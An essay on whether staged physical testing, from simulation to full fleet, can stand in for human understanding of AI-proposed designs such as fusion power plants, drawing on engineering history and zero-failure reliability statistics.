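# Physical prototyping and staged testing as a substitute for understanding AI-proposed designs

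## What would it mean to trust an AI's design because it passed its tests?

Staged testing means trying out a design in steps of increasing scale and risk, from small samples of material to a full plant, and deciding at each step whether to continue. Engineers have long relied on it for designs made by people. The question is whether they can also rely on it for AI-proposed designs, where an AI system made the main choices rather than the people who must approve them.

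Suppose an AI hands a team of engineers the drawings for a fusion power plant. The engineers can read the drawings and order the parts, but they cannot say why the magnets have that particular shape, or why the cooling channels double back on themselves. They propose to build a prototype of one piece, see whether it works, build a larger piece, and carry on until they have a plant. (AI safety writers have a thought experiment close to this one, about an AI asked for a fusion power generator, which comes up later under what a passed test leaves unasked.)

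A passed test shows that a particular object did what the engineers wanted, under particular conditions and for a particular time. Approving a plant means predicting that a different object will work for decades under varying conditions. The test envelope is the set of conditions, durations and questions that the tests covered, and a plant in service will eventually leave it. Engineers can use their understanding of an ordinary design to predict how it will behave outside the envelope, but they need some other basis for that prediction with the AI's design, which they don't understand.

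### Three parts of understanding

Here, understanding a design means being able to say why it works, predict how it will behave outside tested conditions, and name the ways it could fail. Testing relates differently to each of these abilities.

The ability to say why a design works is the easiest of the three for a test to replace. If a magnet reaches its field and holds it for a month, the team knows that it can do so, even if no one has a theory of its shape. But the team loses the other benefits of having a theory, which are mostly the other two abilities.

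The tests already done are not enough to predict how a plant will behave outside the tested conditions. The team can always test more conditions, but it would have to test every condition the plant will meet to remove the need for such predictions. Some of those conditions, such as thirty years of neutron damage, do not exist anywhere until a plant has produced them.

Testing is often better than thinking at finding failure modes, the particular ways in which a design can stop working or do harm, because hardware can break in ways that nobody predicted. But a test shows only the failures that its own conditions cause. A test that runs without a failure identifies no new failure modes, and a team that does not understand the design has little idea which conditions would have revealed them.

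### The parts of a fusion plant

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Most planned plants would burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. IBM Research's *Next-generation algorithms could move fusion from the lab to the grid* explains that the fuel has to be hotter than the core of the Sun. At such temperatures it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons. No solid vessel could hold the plasma in direct contact, so magnets confine it. This works because charged particles spiral along a magnetic field, as IEEE Spectrum's *Nuclear Fusion's New Idea* describes. A tokamak's field is symmetric around a ring, while a stellarator's field twists in three dimensions, and the coils that make it usually do too.

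Each reaction produces a helium nucleus and a neutron, and the neutron carries about four fifths of the energy. The neutron has no charge, so it flies straight out through the magnetic field. It hits the first wall, the surface facing the plasma, and then the blanket, which captures neutrons, carries away their heat and breeds tritium from lithium. A plant has to make its own tritium because tritium decays with a half-life of about twelve years and hardly occurs in nature. Abdou, Morley and colleagues, in *Blanket/first wall challenges and required R&D on the pathway to DEMO*, call the blanket and first wall together the key nuclear component of a fusion reactor, and note that ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, does not have a breeding blanket.

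Neutrons damage the materials they pass through. Engineers measure this damage in displacements per atom (dpa), the average number of times radiation has knocked each atom out of place. Most displaced atoms drop back into some site in the crystal, but the defects that remain can harden a metal, make it brittle or cause it to swell.

People do not fully understand their own designs for these parts either. Abdou, Ying and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific Framework for Advancing Blanket/FW/Tritium Fuel Cycle Systems*, told a US advisory panel that nobody could yet predict how a blanket would work in the fusion environment, and that blankets designed with the knowledge then available would not work. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026) still lists blankets among its six challenge areas, along with structural materials, plasma-facing components, confinement,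 the fuel cycle and whole-plant integration. An AI-proposed plant would therefore worsen an existing lack of understanding, and the fair comparison is with a human design that its makers only partly understand.

### From simulation to fleet

Full staged testing of such a plant would have seven stages: simulation, material sample, component, subsystem, integrated prototype, pilot plant and fleet.

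Simulation is the cheapest kind of test. *Chinese start-up tackles fusion energy software bottleneck with help of AI* (Chen, 2026) reports on FusionAlpha, a simulator meant to let developers try reactor designs on a computer before they pay for experiments. Some AI platforms now screen thousands of designs this way. A simulation can show that a design conflicts with the physics in its code, but it can't reveal an effect that the code leaves out, no matter how many times developers run it.

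Testing material samples provides the first facts that no programmer put in, such as how strong a steel is after irradiation or how fast a liquid metal corrodes it. But these tests usually expose a sample to only one or two influences at a time, an approach researchers call separate-effects testing.

A component adds shape, joints, and steep temperature differences from one side to the other. Abdou, Ying and colleagues give an example from blankets that use liquid metal as coolant. The metal heats most strongly near the first wall and tends to rise, while the magnetic field resists its motion. Together these effects can create stagnant zones in a channel, or even reverse the flow, which changes how heat, tritium and corrosion products move. Nobody could learn this by testing a sample of the metal or the wall. Researchers found it by modelling idealised geometry at limited parameters, and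 Abdou and colleagues wanted experiments at higher ones. People therefore knew from theory which test to run, which they would not know with an opaque design.

A subsystem test joins components that affect one another, such as a blanket module, its coolant loop and the equipment that extracts tritium. How much tritium leaks through the pipe walls depends on the combined effects of flow, heat, chemistry and the state of the surfaces. *US Blanket Facilities Anticipated for Fusion Pilot Plant Preparation* (Kessel, 2022) lists what should come before a pilot plant: a blanket test facility without any radiation, tests of blanket surrogates with neutrons from fission, tests of materials with neutrons from fusion, and an assembly for the tritium fuel cycle. Each reproduces only some of a plant's conditions.

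Only an integrated prototype, with a burning plasma inside real magnets and walls, combines all the conditions. Abdou and colleagues state that laboratory facilities cannot combine them all in one test, or fully reproduce how neutrons heat a thick structure from within. Some interactions can therefore first appear in the prototype, after most of the money has been spent on building it.

A pilot plant mainly adds operating time. Month after month, it has to breed its own fuel, send out electricity, accumulate neutron damage (measured in dpa) and undergo repair by remote handling. It is the first stage at which late failures, which give no sign until after long operation or accumulated damage, could appear. A fleet then adds many copies, built by different suppliers and run by different crews, over enough plant-years for rare events to occur. By then people depend on the electricity, so the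 fleet is not purely a test.

Private developers already plan in stages like these. According to the roadmap's survey of companies, Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to follow a demonstration tokamak, SPARC, with a power plant, ARC, and Thea Energy plans to follow a stellarator, Eos, with a power plant, Helios.

A team still needs understanding to decide whether to move from one stage to the next, because that decision depends on a prediction about conditions no one has tested. Abdou and colleagues' version of staged testing therefore runs theory and modelling alongside every step of experiment. Validated models have to extend what people know beyond the range of existing facilities before the next step makes sense. An engineering team with an AI's drawings and no theory would have results from the tests it had already run, but little basis for predicting how the next machine would behave.

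Staging still helps without a good prediction if the team knows that the worst outcome of the next step is tolerable, and it can sometimes know that without understanding the design. A test rig with known amounts of tritium and magnetic energy can do only a limited amount of harm, whatever its cooling channels are for. This is probably the best argument for building in stages. It works well while the steps are small and each rig holds modest amounts of both, but less well for the step from separate laboratory rigs to an integrated prototype, because nobody knows how to make that step small.

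### AI-proposed designs in 2026

So far AI-proposed designs have mostly stayed at the simulation stage. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed example for simple mechanical parts. Each problem gives the AI a load case, such as an arch bridge, which specifies where the part is supported, what forces act on it and what space it may fill. The AI must then produce a computer-aided design (CAD) model of an aluminium part that uses as little material as possible while keeping its safety factor between 2 and 5. The safety factor is the stress at which the metal yields divided by the highest stress in the part. Below 2 the part is too weak, and above 5 it wastes metal. The researchers worked with mechanical engineers to write 20 load cases, then varied each over five sizes and five levels of force to make 500 problems.

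They distinguish three approaches. In a purely generative one, a language model writes the CAD code, and the usual score measures how closely the shape matches a reference. In an agentic one, models also receive images of the result and revise it. Their own hybrid adds a physics calculation to that loop. One agent plans the part, a second writes the code, a third checks the geometry, and a fourth runs a finite-element analysis, which divides the part into small cells and computes the stress in each. The agents can read the check results but cannot change them, and they get ten attempts at each problem.

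With the physics calculation, 49 of 83 designs (59%) landed in the target range of safety factors. When the researchers switched it off and let the agents judge by appearance alone, 6 of 27 did (22%), and most of the misses were overbuilt. The second group is small, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0008). Newer models have since overtaken all four that were used (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), so the absolute rates are probably out of date. The parts averaged 83 faces, against 24 in earlier work, and the code ran without error slightly more often, but Berger and colleagues say that no previous study is directly comparable.

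They also remark that designs from earlier generative systems look plausible but carry no guarantee of working. They say this in their introduction and did not measure it, though the 22% figure is consistent with it. Even with the physics check, about four designs in ten missed the range. The most common faults were parts that extended beyond the allowed space and parts made of disconnected pieces. The check covers only steady loads, and they leave vibration and heat for future research. Nobody made any of the parts in metal. An engineer could understand any of them in an afternoon, so although the study shows AI proposing designs, it does not address designs that people cannot understand.

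Fusion has examples closer to that problem. In *A proof-of-concept for automated AI-driven stellarator coil optimization*, Kaptanoglu and Gil (2026) let software search for stellarator coils without supervision, with either a genetic algorithm or a language model choosing which cases to run next. The genetic algorithm produced 443 sets of coils. People still chose the plasma shape and the scoring, so the designs are only partly AI-proposed. In simulations of one set of coils, shifts of 1.38 millimetres doubled the error in the magnetic field, on a device with a radius of one metre. In another simulated comparison, coils optimised without a term for stress would have bent by about 16 centimetres under their own magnetic forces. Adding a penalty on stress reduced that to about 1 centimetre but made the field somewhat less accurate. *Diffusion for Fusion* (2025) uses a generative model to propose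 stellarators with characteristics that did not occur in its training data.

In one recent case, people accepted an AI's proposal without building anything because they could check it by reasoning. Landreman's *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces* (2026) gave exact solutions for a plasma in balance with a magnetic field, of a kind that a 1967 conjecture held to be very unlikely. A follow-up, *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry* (2026), extends them to fields that lack stellarator symmetry, which Landreman's had. A team of Gemini 4 agents proposed the extended solutions, finding promising candidates within hours, and the human authors came to understand them by rederiving every step. But these fields are idealised and take only a few lines of algebra, and no one can derive the design of a power plant that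 way.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have built a fusion plant that an AI originated. In the projects nearest to construction, AI works on machines that people conceived. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its collaboration with Commonwealth Fusion Systems as simulating the plasma, finding good ways to run the machine, and discovering control strategies. Thea Energy is developing a digital twin of Helios, a detailed software copy, with Nvidia and Synopsys, according to Nuclear News' *Thea Energy collaborates with AI companies to develop stellarator digital twin* (2026); the plant itself is still only at the preconceptual design stage. Proctor's *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant* (2026) reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems has published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics, an account that would be missing for a design nobody could follow. The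 U.S. Department of Energy expects a pilot plant in the 2030s. Until then, evidence on how a poorly understood design fares in the later stages of testing has to come from other technologies, and from designs that people made.

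## When has testing worked without understanding?

People have often relied on things they could not explain, because tests had shown that they worked. Examples include early aircraft propellers, the catalyst used to make ammonia, many medicines and the standard way of running a tokamak. These cases are the best evidence that testing can be enough, and their details show why it was.

### Propellers

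In 1917 engineers had no theory that reliably predicted how a propeller blade of a given shape would perform, so William Durand and E. P. Lesley of Stanford University relied on measurement. They made 48 model propellers, with shapes spaced fairly evenly across the range designers might want, tested them in a wind tunnel, and published coefficients for designers to use. *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II* added 16 more shapes and a model with adjustable pitch. Durand and Lesley systematically varied the features that define a blade's shape, along with the air speed and rotation speed (Painter 2023, *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*).

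The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti later used these tests as a case study in how engineers know things. In the method, which he called parameter variation, engineers change the features of a device step by step, record how it performs, and use the record where they lack a theory. They can do this without knowing why a blade works, but only if performance changes smoothly with shape, so that an untested blade performs much like the tested ones on either side of it.

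Testing with models also requires a way to predict full-size performance from the results. Shipbuilders had met this problem decades earlier. William Froude, who towed model ships in a tank in his garden at Torquay, divided a ship's resistance into friction and wave-making because his rule for scaling up a model held only for the waves. So a model test depends on some theory even when nobody has a theory of the design. Durand and Lesley were at least able to check their models against five full-size propellers on one aeroplane, as they reported in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*.

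Propeller theory took years to catch up with testing. When Durand and Lesley (1925) compared their measurements with calculations, the calculations needed corrections, and no generally accepted theory gave the size of those corrections. The test data helped to fill this gap. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* used the data to study how a propeller acts on the air, and found that under flight conditions a measure of the slipstream's speed rose linearly with blade-tip speed. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes research engineers using experiment and theory together in this way to judge how far a theory can be trusted in design.

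A wind tunnel test can still mislead people about how a part will perform on a particular aircraft. In 1928 American government researchers found that a new cowling, the metal cover around an air-cooled engine, greatly reduced drag. NASA's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* points out that the cowling flew very successfully on two aircraft, a Curtiss Hawk and a Lockheed Air Express, but would have done much less for a Stinson. Someone with only the test result would have had no reason to expect the difference.

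### The ammonia catalyst

Factories make ammonia by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over a catalyst, a solid that speeds up the reaction. Chemists first made ammonia over iron in 1905. About five years later, a team at the German company BASF arrived at iron with small amounts of alumina and potassium oxide during a search that covered thousands of candidates. The first high-pressure plant opened in 1913. Manufacturers have since added other ingredients but still use the basic recipe.

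Understanding came much later. According to the Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025), the process has hardly changed in over a century, and researchers have only now worked out how the ingredients of the industrial catalyst interact. *Decoding technical multi-promoted ammonia synthesis catalysts* (Sandoval-Díaz, Blume and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that announcement, says that earlier knowledge of the reaction came from simplified model systems, which made it hard to connect the real catalyst's structure with its activity. So chemists already had a partial theory, but it described systems simpler than the catalyst used in factories.

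This is probably the best example of a search that succeeded without understanding. The test directly measured what the team wanted to maximize, the amount of ammonia produced. When a candidate made little, the chemists went on to the next one. The factory then used the same material in larger quantities, and its operators could see from the output whether the catalyst was still working. Hardly any part of a fusion plant is like that. A blanket, for example, behaves differently at full size because heat and flow vary across it.

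### High-confinement mode

On 4 February 1982, physicists in Garching, near Munich, were running a routine series of heated plasmas in a fusion device, the ASDEX tokamak, when their measurements suddenly changed. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *This discovery made ITER possible* (2022) recounts that many of them at first blamed impure plasma, and that American colleagues thought the Garching team had measured wrongly. Friedrich Wagner, who led the work, convinced the sceptics that September after an hour of questioning. Other laboratories soon produced the same effect.

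Before the ASDEX tokamak experiments, physicists had found that the more they heated a plasma, the worse it held its heat. Above a certain heating power, however, the ASDEX plasma formed an insulating layer at its edge and held its energy about twice as well. Physicists call this state high-confinement mode, or H-mode. Tokamaks everywhere now use it and ITER's design depends on it, yet for four decades nobody could derive from basic physics how much heating a plasma needs to enter it.

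They used a formula fitted to measurements instead. The standard version, from 2008, gives the threshold power in megawatts as

P = 0.0488 × n^0.717 × B^0.803 × S^0.941

where n is the plasma's density in units of 10^20 particles per cubic metre, B is the magnetic field in tesla, and S is the plasma's surface area in square metres. Doubling the density, for instance, raises the threshold by about 64%. For ITER at full field and a density of 1, the formula gives 86 megawatts. Delabie, Solano and colleagues, in *Empirical scaling of the L-H threshold power for metal wall tokamaks*, report that it rests on 1,024 data points. These came from existing machines, where a plasma that gets too little heating just stays in its old state and costs the operators some machine time.

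But most of those machines had carbon walls, and ITER will have tungsten ones. When ASDEX Upgrade and the European tokamak JET replaced their carbon walls with metal, the threshold in matching runs fell by about 25% and 30% respectively. Physicists still disagree about the reason. On JET, injecting nitrogen raised the threshold again, but on ASDEX Upgrade they saw no such effect.

Delabie and colleagues fitted new formulas to 481 transitions in three machines with metal walls. A second puzzle was that the threshold on JET roughly doubled depending on where the plasma's exhaust struck the wall, so they give two forecasts from each formula. They consider the higher one anomalous because it comes from JET alone. The table shows some of their forecasts in megawatts. For comparison, ITER is due to have 73 megawatts of heating and SPARC 25.

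| Formula fitted to | ITER, density 0.5 | ITER, density 1 | SPARC, density 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 data, mostly carbon walls | 52 | 86 | 22 |
| Metal walls, using the main magnetic field | 38 or 74 | 80 or 155 | 19 or 36 |
| Metal walls, using the field made by the plasma's own current | 56 or 93 | 117 or 196 | 26 or 44 |
| Metal walls, using the main field and the plasma current | 61 or 105 | 142 or 245 | 27 or 47 |

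ITER would enter H-mode at the lower density, where most forecasts of the power needed are within what it can supply. But the formula based on the plasma's own field fits existing machines somewhat better than the one based on the main field, and it predicts that ITER would need nearly 50% more power. Hundreds of measurements have not settled which formula to use on a machine of a different size.

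De Lucca, Ricci and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL offered a theory in *Theory for the power threshold of the L-H transition in tokamaks* (2026). They simulated the edge of a plasma while raising the heating. Once the edge is hot enough, turbulence there makes neighbouring layers of plasma flow at different speeds, and this shearing suppresses the turbulence. Less heat escapes, so the edge gets hotter and the shearing gets stronger. When the researchers removed the average flow from the simulation, the high heat losses returned at once. They then derived how the threshold should depend on density, magnetic field and size, and needed measurements only to set the constants multiplying their formulas.

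The theory accounts for 87% of the variation in threshold power in the standard database, against 83% for the 2008 formula. Within the range of conditions already tested, forty years of measurement without an explanation had therefore produced predictions almost as good as the theory's. The theory's main benefit is outside that range, because it explains relationships that the older formula only described. It predicts minimum powers of 43 ± 11 megawatts for ITER and 26 ± 7 megawatts for SPARC, whose planned heating is slightly below the central estimate.

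*Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) treats the matter as settled, with the caveat that the model still has to be validated. Even with that caveat, the conclusion may be premature. *When heat transport flips* (Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, 2026) describes a rival simulation that took a year on a supercomputer. It shows one kind of turbulence abruptly replacing another, but its results do not yet match the measured values. *A Unified theory of transport barriers (TBs) in magnetically confined systems* (2026) proposes a third explanation.

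H-mode also makes the edge of the plasma throw out bursts of energy at regular intervals. These are harmless in small machines such as ASDEX Upgrade, but ITER's vessel has four times the radius, and its bursts would probably carry ten to fifteen times the energy, enough to melt the wall. Physicists know this in advance and have found two promising remedies. One is a weak extra magnetic field, which reduces the confinement time by 10 to 20%. The other is a change in the plasma's shape and edge density that replaces the large bursts with thousands of tiny ones per second. A team that knew only that H-mode worked in a small tokamak could have built the large one without knowing that the bursts would melt its wall.

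So testing has succeeded with H-mode so far. H-mode has worked in every machine where people have tried it at length, but ITER, where they need it most, has not yet run.

### An antenna, some medicines and an argument

A small antenna on NASA's ST5 mission may be the closest thing to an AI-proposed design that has already gone into service. An evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, produced its crooked wire shape. Nobody could explain why each bend was there, but engineers understood radio waves well enough to calculate the signal from any bent wire, and they could measure the finished antenna on the ground before launch. With a fusion blanket, engineers would lack both an explanation of the design and a complete understanding of the physics involved.

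Doctors also prescribed aspirin for most of a century before pharmacologists discovered how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex John London drew on this history in 2019 to defend the use of opaque AI systems in medicine. He argued that doctors' knowledge of causes is patchy and that some treatments with convincing theories behind them have turned out to be useless or harmful. If explanations are that unreliable, a doctor has better reason to trust a system whose accuracy has been tested than one that merely comes with a good explanation.

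One objection is that a system that is accurate in one hospital may not be accurate in another, and a doctor who knew how it worked might foresee the failure. A defender of London's position could answer that the second hospital should test the system too, and use it only for the purposes for which it has passed. I find no flaw in that answer for medicine, where there are thousands of patients and each is a new case.

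A power plant is a single case, and the only way to test it fully is to build it. Testing has limits even in medicine, where some drugs caused harm that was discovered only after years of use.

### A controlled experiment

*The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*, by Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer, directly compares how people design with and without testing, which stories about propellers and catalysts cannot do. The researchers asked 28 students to design a container that would protect a raw egg from a fall, using materials such as pipe cleaners, popsicle sticks and foam. Each student had 25 minutes to design and then 15 minutes to build a final version from fresh materials. The researchers randomly assigned students to a group that got a carton of eggs and encouragement to run test drops while designing, or to a group that could not test. They then dropped each finished container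 from one foot, two feet and so on until the egg cracked.

Containers from the testing group survived drops from an average of 6.1 feet, against 3.3 feet for the other group, a difference that chance would produce less than 3% of the time. The three best designs, at 15, 13 and 10 feet, all came from students who had tested, and they raise that group's average substantially. Dow and colleagues note that the testers may have learned about their designs' flaws or just become better at building them, since many built the same thing several times.

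Twelve of the students had done an egg drop before, and they seemed to get more out of testing. Testers in this group reached 8.7 feet and non-testers 3.8, compared with 4.3 and 2.8 among the beginners. With so few people this could be chance (p = 0.13), but it fits the idea that people learn more from a test when they already know what to look for. One tester made a mistake that a team with an opaque design would recognize. He held his egg in a wooden frame, watched it break from low heights, and added a platform and a parachute. He never worked out that the frame was jabbing the egg, and his final design survived a drop of one foot.

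The experiment is small, and an egg drop is very different from a power plant. The students were also testing their own designs, which they understood at least in part. Still, the results include every participant, even those whom testing did not help.

### When tests are enough

One condition the successful cases share is that tests were cheap enough to run many times: dozens of propellers, hundreds of plasma transitions, thousands of catalysts. BASF's chemists could succeed even if nearly every catalyst they tried failed. A team that can pay for only one integrated fusion prototype cannot search this way.

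Failures also showed up quickly and did little damage. People could soon see that an egg had cracked, a catalyst worked poorly or a plasma had stayed in its old state, and they could try again. Engineers fixed a dangerous instability in the F-1 rocket engine by firing it repeatedly, but they did this on test stands. If the first sign of a fault in a fusion plant is a melted wall, engineers lose a large part of the machine each time they discover one.

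The test conditions were close to those of actual use. The catalyst, for example, was exposed to the same gases in the laboratory as in the factory. Results changed when conditions differed in a way that seemed unimportant. Tokamaks with metal walls had a different threshold from those with carbon walls, and the 2008 formula did not include wall material. A team without a theory has little to help it decide which differences matter.

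Finally, people moved only slightly beyond what they had tested. A designer choosing a blade between two of Durand and Lesley's models took a small step. Delabie and colleagues show that ITER is a mixed case. Its magnetic field and density lie within the range of their data, but its plasma surface area is 680 square metres, nearly five times JET's 139. SPARC's field and density reach or pass the edge of the data. The forecasts for both machines could be right, but the existing measurements cannot confirm them.

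Tests of steel samples and small coolant loops for an AI-proposed plant could meet all of these conditions, but tests of an integrated prototype would meet few of them.

### The failures people forget

Famous successes are a biased sample. Historians write about the ammonia catalyst because it worked. They are much less likely to write about products that passed their tests, went into use without an explanation of how they worked, and then disappeared. Without a count of those products, nobody can use the cases above to estimate how often relying on testing alone turns out well.

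The objection is right about the rate of success. It is weaker against the narrower claim that tests can be enough when they are cheap, realistic and survivable, because each of those features helps for a plain reason and some of the evidence includes failures. The egg-drop results include the student who scored one foot as well as the one who scored fifteen. The H-mode researchers reported that their formula failed after a change of wall. These failures also occurred where one would expect, with a designer who could not interpret his results and a machine operating outside the conditions of earlier tests.

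The historical cases have another bias that is harder to correct. In all of them, people used some knowledge of the subject to choose what to test. Froude knew to separate friction from wave resistance, and BASF's chemists knew that iron could catalyze ammonia synthesis before they began adding other substances to it. An AI-proposed design could come from a part of the design space where people have no such knowledge, and none of these successes shows how well testing works there.

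## How much can a run of successful tests prove?

Unlike BASF's chemists, a fusion developer will not have thousands of trials to learn from and is more likely to have a short run of successful tests. Statistics can quantify how much such a run proves. The calculation uses only the test results, so it gives the same answer whether or not anyone understands the design. Understanding affects what a team can reasonably believe before the first test, which matters most when the required failure rate is low.

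### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a team operates a new emergency valve n times and it works every time. Call the unknown probability of failure on each attempt p. If the attempts are independent, so that one outcome doesn't change the odds of the next, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. A large p would make a perfect record unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so they look for the value of p at which

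(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for p gives an upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all n tests succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. After 30 successes the exact limit is 9.5%, and the short formula gives 10%. After 300 successes both give about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the short formula to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications. After 50 operations without a complication, the upper limit on the risk is still nearly 6%.

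After 30 successes, this limit means that a valve that failed more than one time in ten would have had less than one chance in 20 of passing the whole test. People easily misread it as a 95% chance that the valve fails less than one time in ten. The limit also applies only within the test envelope, so 30 successes with a cold valve are evidence only about a cold valve.

### Years without a failure

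Pumps and magnets run continuously, so it is more useful to estimate their failure rate per year, λ. If the rate is constant, the probability of no failure in a total running time T is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on λ of about 3/T. The team can add up the running time of several devices to get T, which is why engineers count device-years.

Say a developer wants to show that a pump runs for an average of ten years between failures, a rate of 0.1 per year. Setting 3/T equal to 0.1 gives T = 30 failure-free device-years, which would take one prototype 30 years or ten prototypes three years. The formula gives the same result for both programmes because it assumes that an old pump is no more likely to fail than a new one. But none of the ten pumps runs for more than three years, so the faster programme gives no information about failures that begin later, such as those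 from wear.

A zero-failure test, which a design passes only if no unit fails, can also reject good designs. A pump that averages 30 years between failures, three times the required average, has a 63% chance of failing a test of 30 device-years. A pump that averages 100 years has a 26% chance of failing it. A developer who allows one failure needs about 47 device-years of testing to support the same claim.

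A requirement that sounds strict for each part of a plant can be far too loose for the whole plant. Suppose 100 different parts each average ten years between failures, and any failure stops the plant. Together they fail 100 × 0.1 = 10 times a year, or about once every five weeks.

That calculation concerns the parts' true averages, and limits from tests do not add up in the same way. If each of the 100 parts had completed 30 failure-free device-years, it would be a mistake to multiply the limit of 0.1 failures a year by 100, because parts that bad would have failed about 300 times in total during the tests. Taken together, the tests support a limit of 0.1 failures a year for the entire set. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes how combining several 3/n limits compounds their pessimism. The more favourable conclusion depends on the parts failing in the plant only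 for reasons that were also present on their separate rigs, which may not be true of a part whose cooling depends on its neighbours.

### Rates too low to test

Parts that protect people can have much stricter requirements. For civil aircraft, a common one is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend this as reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they argue that no feasible amount of testing could show that a system meets this requirement.

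Two NASA researchers reached the same conclusion that year. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, so testers would have to wait a long time to see it happen:

| Copies on test | Expected time until the first failure |
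|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement, testers would need to run it without failure for about three times the required mean time between failures.

Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's chance of failure per input was 98% after programmers removed the first fault and 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, removing 23 faults would be enough, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause failures most often show up first, so the remaining ones are rarer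 and each repair improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in the repair except another long run without failures. A team that can't say what else a change affects would have to treat the altered design as largely new.

Redundancy is another possibility. If three separately written programs vote on every output, and each fails once in a million runs independently of the others, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But it is hard to show that they fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that both papers cite, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independence would predict. An input that makes one version fail is probably a hard one, so the others are more likely to fail on it too. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers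 could run a redundant system for 100 years, see no joint failures, and still overestimate its reliability several hundredfold. An AI asked for three different cooling systems could build the same mistaken assumption into all of them.

Testing can take far less time for systems that act rarely and can be checked quickly. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, 16 days of testing could replace the million years if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. This approach might suit the logic that shuts a plant down, but it can't shorten the testing of a wall that has to spend years in a neutron flux.

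Both papers are about software, but Littlewood and Strigini say that most of their argument also applies to hardware, because the trouble comes from design faults in complex systems, and a complex system built purely in hardware has those too. They also point out some advantages of physical designs. Metal usually responds smoothly to load, so an engineer can make a part stronger than it needs to be and expect it to survive normal use. This works only if the engineer knows which loads matter, and there may be no one who knows that for an AI-proposed design.

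Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their basic message still held. Computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests, but the main doubt was then whether the simulated test set-up could be trusted. They objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because how much anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had to fail no more than once in ten million demands, and the one for a proposed later reactor no more than once in a billion.

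The alternative is to make such a low failure rate unnecessary, for instance by adding separate safety systems that do not share the main system's faults, or by keeping test rigs small.

### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

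The cars would have to drive further if they did sometimes kill people. Measuring their death rate to within 20%, if it was similar to that of human drivers, would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that they were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show, before the cars were released, that they were safe.

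Waymo, the company that Google's project became, says it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It has also reported driving 4 million miles a week, a rate at which the 275 million miles in the RAND test would take about 16 months. But the RAND test requires miles without a death, and Waymo's headline figures group deaths with serious injuries. On that combined measure, Waymo estimates that it had 95% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Waymo did this analysis itself, though it publishes the data so that others can repeat it. Chance could hardly explain so large a gap.

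Waymo's cars drove these miles after they had begun carrying passengers. Before releasing a version of its system, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough using a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. It uses the crash figures as a check afterwards. So the kind of record that Kalra and Paddock had in mind now exists, but it came from deployment. Waymo could build it in a few years because it runs many similar cars at once, whereas the first fusion plant of a given design will add at most one plant-year of experience per year.

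### What prior knowledge is worth

All these calculations ignore what a team knew about the design before testing. The team can include that knowledge by using Bayesian statistics. It describes its initial belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini use a prior defined by two numbers, a and b. After a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

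((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

For a given a, increasing b has the same effect as adding failure-free hours to the test. For a team with no prior knowledge, treating every failure rate as equally plausible sets a to 1 and b to 0. The formula then becomes t₀ / (t₀ + t), so a machine that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000.
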